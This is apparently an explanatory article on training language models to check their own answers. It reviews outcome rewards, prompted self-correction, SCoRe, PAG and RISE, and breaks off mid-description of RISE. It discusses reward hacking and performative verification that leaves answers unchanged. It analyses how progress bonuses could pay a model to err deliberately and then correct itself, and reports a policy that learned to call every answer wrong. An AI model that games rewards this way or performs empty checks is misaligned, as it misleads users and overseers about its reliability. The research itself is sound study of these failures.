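# Rewarding Language Models for Checking Their Own Answers, and How to Tell Real Checks from Performed Ones

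## What it means to reward a model for checking its own answers

A verification reward is any part of a training signal given to a language model for checking, judging or correcting its own answer. Developers more commonly reward only right answers. They add verification rewards mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can mark the result, because they want a model that catches its own mistakes when nobody is there to mark its work. But if the reward is given for sentences that merely sound like checking ("let me double-check that"), training can produce a model that writes such sentences without catching any mistakes.

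### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on everything written so far, and the software draws one. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does, and the rule that picks the system's next step is called a policy. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) treat the language model as the policy, the next token as the action, and the question plus the response so far as the situation. Training this policy changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

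An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer or passes a set of tests. In the simplest case, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Liu and colleagues instead give 1 for a right answer inside the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer inside the box, and −1 for no box. The reasoning isn't scored, so a lucky guess earns as much as a careful derivation of the right answer.

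Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning that uses an outcome reward and no reward for checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a well-known case, R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade the model's answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and added an equally weighted format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

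R1-Zero learned by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of responses to the same question and takes their average reward as the yardstick. The relative score of response *i*, which the literature calls its advantage, is

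A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of eight responses. If the question is 17 × 24 and two of the eight responses end in the right answer, 408, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right response then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong responses less probable. A cap limits how much credit a single update can give for changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

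If six of the eight had been right, a right response would have scored only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score depends entirely on a response's value relative to the other responses to the same prompt.

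Under an outcome reward, GRPO gives the same score to every token in a response. A "let me verify this" that checks nothing, inside a right response, receives +1.73, the same as the multiplication that produced 408. A bonus for checking can make matters worse. If one of the six wrong responses earns 0.5 because it contains a checking passage, the group's mean rises to 0.31 and that response's score goes from −0.58 to +0.44, so training makes a wrong answer more probable.

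### Why developers wanted more than outcome rewards

One complaint about outcome rewards is that they carry little information. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a single reward at the end of a response "may not be sufficient and efficient" for complex mathematics, and it also tries scoring each step with a trained reward model. DeepSeek later declined to use such models on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without the quality the score is meant to measure. An answer key is hard to exploit, and adding anything to it gives up some of that protection.

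A more practical complaint is that a model that solves more problems after training, but cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, leaves the user to check them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an answer checker during training but none at test time, when the model has to work out on its own whether it made a mistake. Most real use also lacks a checker.

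Rewarding a model only for right final answers does not reliably teach it to check answers. Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way, then had them judge solutions written by another model. Judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. They conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a corresponding gain in learning to verify solutions. That is fair for the two smaller models but too strong for the largest. They also cite earlier work that criticizes "fake verification", text that appears to check the reasoning but has little effect on the final answer. Liu and colleagues give "superficial self-reflection" as their reason for rewarding verdicts directly.

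### Prompted self-correction before and after 2024

The obvious alternative to a new reward is to prompt a finished model to review its answer and try again, which requires no further training. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from doing so. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged those gains in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They defined intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside information on whether it was right, and tested it by having models answer, review their answers, and answer again. Accuracy fell for all four models on both main benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on common sense).

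| Model | GSM8K: first answer → one round → two rounds | CommonSenseQA: first answer → one round → two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Some of these drops are small in absolute terms. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K amounts to thirteen questions. Llama-2's drop was much larger, as was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, where the request to review seems to have pushed the model towards another plausible option.

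The earlier gains had two sources. In some experiments, researchers used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 75.9% to 84.3%, but the model can only repair wrong answers and has no chance to break right ones by revising them into wrong ones. Without the key, GPT-3.5 broke more answers than it repaired. Other gains came from a poor first prompt. On a task of writing a text that includes given words, a method called Self-Refine was reported to raise the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

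*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found no study in which models successfully corrected themselves using their own prompted feedback, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been fine-tuned on large sets of corrections. Kamoi and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is judging, because models can revise well with sound feedback but cannot reliably produce it about their own work. A few months later, Kumar and colleagues reported the same pattern as their starting point for training. When they prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers on a set of competition mathematics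 problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

Later results are more encouraging, but uneven. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found gains on every benchmark when they pooled the models. The largest gain was on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on these problems rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed none of its right answers to wrong ones. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, and a much stronger Gemini model gained one point.

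These results support Kamoi and colleagues' exception more than they overturn the rule. A second pass also uses extra computation, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether it does better than a majority vote over several fresh attempts. When Huang and colleagues made that comparison for debate between copies of a model, voting scored 88.2% and debate scored 83.0%, with nine responses each.

Reasoning models, which write long deliberations before answering, have less to gain from being asked to review their answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, finds that the methods bring these models limited improvement and take a lot of time. One plausible reason is that the models already re-examine their work in the first response. But they can still judge it poorly. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly judged its own flawed reasoning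 in 17.3% of cases, against 44.1% for another model's flawed reasoning. Both tests used only flawed reasoning, so they show how often the model missed an error but not how often it would have approved sound work. The miss rate alone gives little reason to trust the model's approvals.

### The two links of a real check

A check ends in a verdict, the model's statement that its own answer is right or wrong. It is a real check when two links hold:

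- the verdict depends on whether the answer is right; and
- the final answer depends on the verdict.

A performative check is text that has the form of a check but lacks either link. The term describes how the text functions and doesn't imply an intent to deceive.

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the policy might draft the answer 398 because it miscalculated 17 × 4 as 58. When both links hold, it recomputes 340 + 68 = 408, writes that 398 is wrong, and answers 408.

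A check can reach the right verdict without changing the answer. For example, the policy does the same recomputation and writes that 398 is wrong, but still gives 398 in the last line of its response.

The link to correctness can also fail on its own. Suppose the policy writes "Double-checking: yes, that is correct" after every draft, whether or not the draft is right, and here it answers 398. The answer still depends on those words, because if a tester changes "correct" to "wrong", the policy recomputes and answers 408.

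If neither link exists, the policy writes the same reassuring words and answers 398, and it still answers 398 when a tester changes the verdict to "wrong."

| Which links hold | Draft 398: verdict, then answer | Answer if a tester reverses that verdict | Draft 408: verdict, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "wrong", 408 | 398 | "right", 408 |
| Only from correctness to verdict | "wrong", 398 | 398 | "right", 408 |
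| Only from verdict to answer | "right", 398 | 408 | "right", 408 |
| Neither | "right", 398 | 398 | "right", 408 |

Published cases match the rows where the verdict doesn't affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) shows a verification step by the model Nemotron3-Nano that had almost no effect: altering it changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a billion. The same paper describes test problems on which a model's answers did not follow its own verification steps and were wrong every time, until the experimenters altered its internal activity.

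A model's answer can also improve without help from its written check. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), experimenters inserted arithmetic mistakes into the reasoning of R1 models. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the mistake remained in the text. The models corrected the mistake in writing in fewer than 6% of cases. The paper attributes this to a correction inside the network that does not appear in words. Even if that explanation is wrong, a right final answer does not prove that the written check produced it.

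Both links can be stronger or weaker, and the verdict can wrongly approve or wrongly reject an answer. A policy that calls every draft wrong has a verdict as uninformative as one that calls every draft right, and it also wastes effort and spoils good answers. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) finds that reflection, text in which a model re-examines its earlier output, improves reasoning only if the chance of rejecting correct steps is small enough. Balanced accuracy accounts for both errors by averaging the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a verdict that never varies scores 50%.

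### Why a single transcript cannot settle the matter

The last column of the table is the same in all four rows. When the draft is right, a working check and an empty one both produce "408, that is right, 408". A real check should confirm a right answer, so a check that leaves the answer unchanged may be either real or performative.

Seeing a check approve a right answer reveals little about whether the check is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a real check approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, while a performative check approves everything. Each approval of a right answer multiplies the odds that the check is real by 0.95, so even ten approvals multiply them by only about 0.6. Each approval of a wrong answer multiplies the odds by 0.3, so ten of them almost rule out a real check.

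Even a perfect check leaves a correct answer unchanged, which researchers can overlook. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines 1,704 late reasoning steps, from 314 responses, that its method had flagged as confabulated. The model's committed answer never changed during any of these steps. The paper interprets this as a sign of empty continuation, arguing that genuine verification should have led to at least some revisions. That expectation is reasonable only if a fair number of the 314 committed answers were wrong.

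A transcript in which a model dramatically corrects itself is also not enough, by itself, to show that the model checked its answer. A model that writes "wait, that is wrong" after every draft and starts again will sometimes reach the right answer, and that transcript will look like excellent self-correction. The same doubt applies, when it is read alone, to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek published from R1-Zero's training, in which the model breaks off with "Wait, wait" and reworks the problem. To tell real checks from performed ones, a tester needs the model's verdicts on many right and many wrong drafts, and needs to see what happens to the answer when the verdict changes.

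### What a verification reward can pay for

Developers have three targets to choose from. They can reward a better second attempt, as Kumar and colleagues do by scoring whether the revision improves on the first answer. They can reward a correct verdict, as Liu and colleagues do by comparing the policy's judgment of its own answer with the answer checker's, though this leaves open whether the final answer follows the judgment. Or they can reward the visible form of reflection, such as a set phrase or a section headed "verification", much as DeepSeek used a format reward for tags around the reasoning. A policy can earn this last reward without judging its answer correctly or basing its final answer on that judgment.

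## Rewarding a better second attempt

Work on rewarding a model for improving its own first answer starts with SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2024. They describe it as the first method to achieve a clearly positive gain from intrinsic self-correction. Later methods reuse parts of it or use it as a baseline.

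### Two attempts at each question

Each SCoRe training episode has two turns. The policy answers a question, receives a fixed instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and answers again. The wording is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it gives no hint. An answer checker scores the first attempt as r1 and the second as r2, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The basic aim is to maximize the expected value of r1 + r2.

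The main measure of success is the gain between attempts, which is the accuracy of the second attempts minus the accuracy of the first. Prompting Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct itself produced a gain of −11.2 points, a drop in accuracy, on a test set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

### Why example corrections did not teach correction

The team first tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. They sampled two-attempt transcripts from Gemini 1.5 Flash and built two kinds of training set. STaR, an existing method, keeps only the transcripts in which the second attempt corrected the first. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong response with a separate correct response to the same question. They also tried each set with extra examples in which both attempts were correct.

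| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0 |

The plain STaR set contained only cases where the answer needed changing, and the model trained on it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. The extra examples fixed that, but they pushed the Pair-SFT model to the other extreme. On the test problems, it never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse, meaning that training produces a policy whose second attempt merely repeats its first.

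They also found a distribution shift, meaning that the mistakes in the training examples, which came from the base model, differ from the mistakes the trained model goes on to make. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model's correction rate rose on first attempts written by the base model but fell on its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because it samples fresh attempts from the current policy throughout training.

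### Why plain reinforcement learning collapses too

Rewarding the second attempt does not by itself prevent behavior collapse. When Kumar and colleagues trained a policy on that reward with no further safeguards, both attempts became more accurate, but the second attempt's gain over the first did not grow, and the policy soon stopped changing its answers.

Their explanation is that two strategies can earn full reward by ending with the right answer to every training question. A policy can learn to find and fix its mistakes, or it can learn to answer well the first time and then change nothing. Only the first strategy helps with a new question that the policy gets wrong at first.

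The model's initial behavior makes the second strategy easier to learn. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points by revising its answers, so a policy could recover all of them by copying its first answer, without learning to repair anything. Collapse then sustains itself, because a policy that rarely changes its answer produces few successful repairs for training to reinforce.

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *PAG* when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to make two attempts at each problem. The share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply during training.

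### Stage I: hold the first attempt still

SCoRe deals with collapse in two stages. Stage I maximizes the average of

r2 − β₂ × KL(policy's first attempt, base model's first attempt)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is zero when they match. The strict penalty applies only to the first attempt. Its weight, β₂, was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, while a general penalty on drift had a weight of 0.01.

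The penalty keeps the policy's first attempt close to the base model's, so the policy cannot raise r2 by answering better at first and copying the result. It can still gain by no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, but any further gain has to come from correcting wrong answers. The penalty also leaves the policy with wrong first attempts to practice correcting, but first attempts hardly improve during Stage I.

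The penalty may not work with every model. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the first-attempt penalty exploded during this kind of training and drove the reward towards zero. The paper suggests that small models may have too little ability to correct themselves for the method to build on. But Jiang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with SCoRe on mathematics and reported no such breakdown, so size alone does not explain the failure.

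*S²R* (2025) returns to supervised fine-tuning as its starting point. Its training transcripts contain one to four attempts, with more for harder problems, and each wrong attempt is followed by a verification that marks it as wrong. Fine-tuning only sets up this checking and retrying, and reinforcement learning then has to make it effective.

### Stage II: pay for progress

Stage II trains both attempts. The first earns r1, and the second earns

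r2 + α × (r2 − r1)

The added term, the progress bonus, is α when the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, −α when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and zero when both attempts are right or both are wrong. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10 for both mathematics and code. They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on MATH.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
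|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Single-turn training (first answers only) | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Single-turn training produced the best first answers, but asking the model to revise still made its answers worse. The other comparisons depend on small differences. The bonus adds 1.8 points to the gain, which is nine of the 500 problems, and the results include no measure of how much scores vary across repeated runs. The results are consistent with both stages helping, but they don't reliably show how much each one helps.

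The paper reports a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Training the model only to repeat its first answers would have produced 11.2 points of that improvement. The result on code is harder to explain this way. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro gained 3.0 points from a second attempt before training and 12.2 points after it (from 52.4% to 64.6%).

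The team also tested whether correction was a good use of extra computation. With a budget of 32 responses per MATH problem, a majority vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 answers that had each gone through one round of correction raised it by 10.5. More rounds added little, with accuracy rising slightly after the second of ten attempts and then leveling off.

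### When a deliberate first error would pay

The progress bonus has an awkward effect on an episode's total reward, which becomes r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1).

| First → second answer | No bonus | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 2, a policy that could answer correctly on its first attempt would earn a reward of 3 by giving a wrong answer and then correcting it, but only 2 by answering correctly both times. Starting with a wrong answer earns more whenever α is above 1, the range that Kumar and colleagues recommend.

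A wrong first attempt can earn more than a right one even if the repair sometimes fails. Suppose the policy always keeps a right answer and repairs a wrong one with probability c. A right first attempt then earns an expected reward of 2, and a wrong one earns c(1 + α). With α = 10, the wrong attempt earns more once c exceeds 2/11, about 18%. A policy that made an error on purpose would probably repair it far more often than that.

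Whether training encourages such errors depends on which tokens receive the bonus. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a later turn's reward also counts towards an earlier turn. The first attempt's credit is

r1 + γ × [r2 + α(r2 − r1)]

With γ = 1, this is the total in the table. Kumar and colleagues state in their appendix that they used γ = 0 in all their experiments. The first attempt's tokens therefore received only r1. A deliberate error lowered that reward by one point, and no later reward made up for it.

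They did try γ = 0.8 once, with α = 1 and without SCoRe's first stage, and the policy collapsed into repeating its answers. That run provides little evidence about deliberate errors, because at those settings the first attempt gets more credit when both answers are right (1.8) than when the second attempt repairs an error (1.6). Making an error and then repairing it earns more credit only when γ × α is greater than 1.

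Setting γ to 0 also changes the effect of the bonus. By the time the policy writes its second attempt, r1 is fixed, so the term −αr1 is the same for every second attempt it could write. Averaged over many samples, that term does not affect the direction of training. This leaves (1 + α) × r2, so with α = 10 the bonus amounts to counting the second attempt eleven times as heavily as the first. The incentive to repair a wrong answer is the same as the incentive to keep a right one. After a right first answer, the policy receives 1 for keeping it and −10 for breaking it. After a wrong one, it receives 11 for a repair and 0 otherwise, so the difference is 11 in both cases. The −αr1 term is still useful because it gives second attempts that leave correctness unchanged a score of 0 or 1, which makes changes in correctness easier to distinguish from noise.

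### Has anyone seen deliberate errors?

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) reimplemented SCoRe with α = 10 on the open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. They describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which could mean either that the first attempt receives only its own reward or that it also receives the second attempt's reward in full.

The accuracy of the first answers does not show whether SCoRe teaches models to make deliberate errors. Across nine benchmarks, Qwen's first answers were right 55.3% of the time after SCoRe and 54.1% after training on single answers. For Gemma, the figures were 32.9% and 37.0%, and SCoRe's results varied much more between runs. Deliberate errors could explain Gemma's shortfall, but so could Stage I, which kept its first attempts close to the base model's for half of the 100 training steps.

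Abbasloo and Cheng do report deliberate errors elsewhere in their work. They note that rewarding the policy for correcting a flawed first answer encourages it to make that answer worse, and that this "has been observed in this codebase". They give no figures and do not say which version of the reward caused it, so this is more a warning from practitioners than a measured result.

Their own method, Self-Disagreement, has the policy answer a question, write a case against its answer in a separate context, rule on that case and answer again. The reward credits the whole exchange jointly, so a later correction does count towards the first answer. A right first answer earns 1, a right ruling earns 0.4, and a right final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. A policy earns 2.4 if it is right throughout, or if it errs at first, meets a wrong challenge, rules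 correctly and then finds the right answer. Erring on purpose gains nothing, because the extra 1 for the correction only replaces the 1 lost on the first answer.

One of the alternatives they tested lacked this balance. It gave only 0.5 for a right first answer and added 0.3 for a correction the policy made by itself, so the totals for the same two routes were 1.9 and 2.7. Even so, after 150 training steps the policy answered 70.6% of 327 questions correctly at the first attempt, against 71.0% under the balanced reward, a difference of one question. Each figure comes from a single run. A policy may not discover an incentive to err within a short training run, but a designer has little reason to leave one in place.

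### Why the theorem on reward shaping does not cover the bonus

A well-known theorem tells designers which bonuses are safe to add. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and the potential Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole episode add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. The final potential has to be zero so that the total depends only on the starting potential, which the policy cannot influence.

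SCoRe's bonus has the form of a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to αr1 after the first attempt and αr2 after the second, but it omits the αr1 term for the step from the question to the first attempt. The potential after the first attempt cancels only if both steps receive a bonus. If SCoRe included the missing term, the total reward would be r1 + (1 + α)r2. With α = 10, two right answers would receive 12 and a repaired error 11, so a deliberate error on the first attempt would no longer increase the reward.

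The final potential is not zero either. To satisfy the theorem, a designer would have to subtract αr2 at the end, which would return the total to r1 + r2 and restore the tie between correcting mistakes and changing nothing. Kumar and colleagues added the bonus to break that tie, whereas the theorem covers only bonuses that leave the best policies unchanged. A bonus that satisfies the theorem could influence which strategy the policy learns first, but both strategies would remain optimal.

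SCoRe's experiments use γ = 0, which reduces the theorem's formula to −Φ(s). This corresponds to the −αr1 term, which has no average effect. The αr2 term, which gives the second attempt its extra weight, falls outside the formula. Setting γ to 0 is what protects SCoRe against deliberate errors, so a designer who copies the bonus but credits the whole episode jointly loses that protection.

### Revising only after a "wrong" verdict

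SCoRe requires a second attempt even when the first is right. PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, requires one only when the model has judged its own answer wrong. The model answers, writes a check that ends in a verdict, and then either stops or revises its answer. PAG's training omits SCoRe's Stage I, and each answer and each verdict scores 1 or 0 against an answer key.

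Under this procedure, a verdict of "right" always leaves the answer in place, but the policy may still give the same answer after a verdict of "wrong".

Jiang and colleagues compared PAG with their own version of SCoRe because the original code was not public. The figures below are first-attempt and final accuracy, averaged over 32 samples per question.

| Model and test | Single-turn training | Plain two-attempt training | SCoRe | PAG |
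|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 61.6 → 62.4 | 62.1 → 64.0 | 61.9 → 63.9 | 62.2 → 65.2 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 32.4 → 32.4 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four mathematics tests | 34.7 → 35.5 | 35.8 → 36.9 | 34.8 → 37.4 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG has the highest final accuracy in every row, 0.9 to 1.5 points above SCoRe. In the last two rows, SCoRe gains more between attempts, but PAG still finishes ahead because its first answers are better. Choosing a system by gain alone would therefore favor the one with lower final accuracy in those rows.

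The table is also a poor replication of SCoRe. SCoRe's final accuracy is slightly below that of plain two-attempt training in the first two rows and only 0.5 points above it in the third. An imperfect reimplementation could explain this. Unlike Gemini 1.5 Flash, these models also lost little or no accuracy from revising after single-turn training, so SCoRe had less of a loss to reverse.

PAG reuses the progress bonus, and a separate test on Qwen2.5-1.5B measured its effect. Final accuracy was 64.7% without the bonus and 64.4% with the bonus alone. It reached 65.2% only when the team also rescaled the scores of answers and verdicts separately, so that rewards for verdicts did not distort those for answers. In this test, the bonus therefore raised accuracy by at most half a point.

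The selective revision matters more. When Jiang and colleagues forced PAG to revise every answer, its second attempts soon stopped differing from its first. In another test, they rewarded each verdict based on the second attempt that followed, and the model learned to call every answer wrong.

The reason is how the rewards add up. If the draft is wrong, a verdict of "wrong" earns 1 plus whatever the revision earns, and a verdict of "right" earns nothing. If the draft is right, a verdict of "right" earns 1, but "wrong" also leads to 1 as long as the policy then repeats its right answer. So if the policy repeats its right answers, calling a draft wrong never earns less than calling it right, and it earns more when the draft is wrong. This strategy is similar to the deliberate first error, and in this case the experimenters observed it, with the share of right answers approved falling to zero.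 Like SCoRe, PAG avoids this by crediting each turn only with its own reward.

With that rule in place, PAG's verdicts became informative. On its own answers to MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy of 78.5%, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.3%. SCoRe, which rewards better second attempts, gave these models no dependable ability to judge whether an answer was right. After SCoRe, the smaller model approved only 14.3% of its right answers and rejected 0.4% of its wrong ones. Two rates that low suggest that most of its responses contained no readable verdict, so they reflect how well the model followed the format more than how well it judged answers. The larger model approved 74.6% of its right answers and rejected 15.2% of its wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of about 45%.

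### Crediting the reflection instead of the answer

*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write reflections that help it succeed on a second attempt. A program checks whether the model has succeeded at a task. If it has failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again with the reflection in view. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the reflection, not those of either answer. The team, from the company Writer, hoped this would teach models to reflect well in general instead of memorizing a task.

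The researchers trained the model on collections of past failures, so the first attempt was not part of the training and no reward could encourage a deliberate error. The tasks were Countdown, in which a model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, and calling software functions with the right parameters.

| | First try: before → after training | Gain from reflection and retry: before → after |
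|---|---|---|
| Function calling, average of four models | 52.9% → 60.6% | 3.5 → 4.7 points |
| Countdown, average of six models | 14.6% → 26.9% | 4.8 → 8.6 points |

Most of the improvement appeared in the first try, before the model had reflected. Bensal and colleagues suggest that training on reflections helps with reasoning in general. Alternatively, some reflections may simply have solved the problem. The reward is the same whether a reflection diagnoses the error or works out the right equation for the model to copy in its retry.

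A program told the model when it was wrong, so the retry figures, like the early prompting results that relied on an answer key, do not measure intrinsic self-correction. The model would also sometimes have succeeded on a second try without reflecting, and the reported results do not include that comparison.

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with ordinary training. The model practices mathematics under GRPO, and its wrong solutions go into an error pool if it answers the question correctly between 33% and 66% of the time, which excludes questions too easy or too hard for it to learn much from. Every five training rounds, the model receives questions from the pool and its failed solutions to them. It writes an analysis and a corrected solution, and if the new answer is right, only the analysis is rewarded.

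On five mathematics benchmarks, ScRPO averaged 64.8% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 77.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 62.5% and 76.4% for plain GRPO. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* scored below plain GRPO with both models in the same comparison, at 61.6% and 75.6%. Practicing on past errors may therefore make a model better at solving problems, provided that ordinary training continues alongside it. These results don't show that the model can find its own errors, because the prompt always told it that the solution was wrong.

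The success rate on the error pool rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for the smaller model and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the larger. These rates are surprisingly low, because the model had answered each of these questions correctly at least a third of the time when it started from scratch. Seeing its own failed solution seems to have made the model more likely to repeat the same mistake, although the unfamiliar response format may account for part of the drop.

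### Successors in 2026

Two papers from 2026 extend these rewards to agents, which act over many steps. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains a model to read an agent's last batch of attempts and write better standing instructions for it. The reward is the agent's average score when it retries the same tasks with the new instructions. Instructions that gave away the answers to those tasks would score well but be useless on other tasks. The model is told to write for future tasks, but the reward does not measure performance on them.

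*R³L* (2026) has an agent reflect on an attempt and then retry. With Qwen2.5-7B, 73.9% of retries scored higher than the original attempt on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 36.5% did so on WebShop, a simulated online store. The rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were 64.7% and 23.7%. Like the results of Bensal and colleagues, these rates alone do not separate the effect of reflection from that of a second attempt. *R³L* also keeps training the model on verified corrections, because the ability to reflect and retry had faded under methods without such training.

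Self-Disagreement tests a harder kind of second attempt, in which the model must respond to an argument against its answer. Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and the same challenges from seventeen models. They counted how often each version kept a right answer when the challenge was wrong, and how often it replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

| Qwen3-8B | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right challenge | Average |
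|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| After SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| After Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |

SCoRe left the average almost unchanged. Its training never included a counterargument, so this result measures transfer to a task it hadn't practiced. Self-Disagreement made the model much firmer, mostly by replacing one kind of error with the other, but it also raised the average by about five points. On Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement raised the average by 17 points, from 59.0% to 76.2%, while SCoRe raised it to 62.5%.

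Evidence from larger models is thin. The largest model that Abbasloo and Cheng trained, Qwen3-14B, rarely gave up right answers even before training, and they predicted that it would change very little. Its accuracy after a challenge rose from 71.1% to 73.4%. The other open models in these experiments had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and Google has not published the size of the Gemini models that SCoRe used.

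## Rewarding a correct verdict on one's own answer

PAG rewarded verdicts so that the model would learn when to revise. A verdict is also useful without a revision, because it can warn a user about a doubtful answer or help a program choose among several answers. Liu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published RISE (Reinforcing Reasoning with Self-Verification) in May 2025. It rewards the verdict itself and doesn't have the model make a second attempt.

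### Solving and judging in one training step

Each training step of RISE has five parts:

1. The model receives 1,024 mathematics problems and writes eight solutions to each.
2. A fixed program, the outcome verifier, compares each answer with the answer key. It gives 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a missing answer box.
3. The software picks 128 of these solutions and puts each one, with its problem, into a prompt. The prompt explains the three scores and asks the model for a brief analysis and a score.
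4. The model writes eight judgments of each solution. A judgment earns 1 if its score exactly matches the outcome verifier's, −0.5 if it does not, and −1 if it contains no boxed score.
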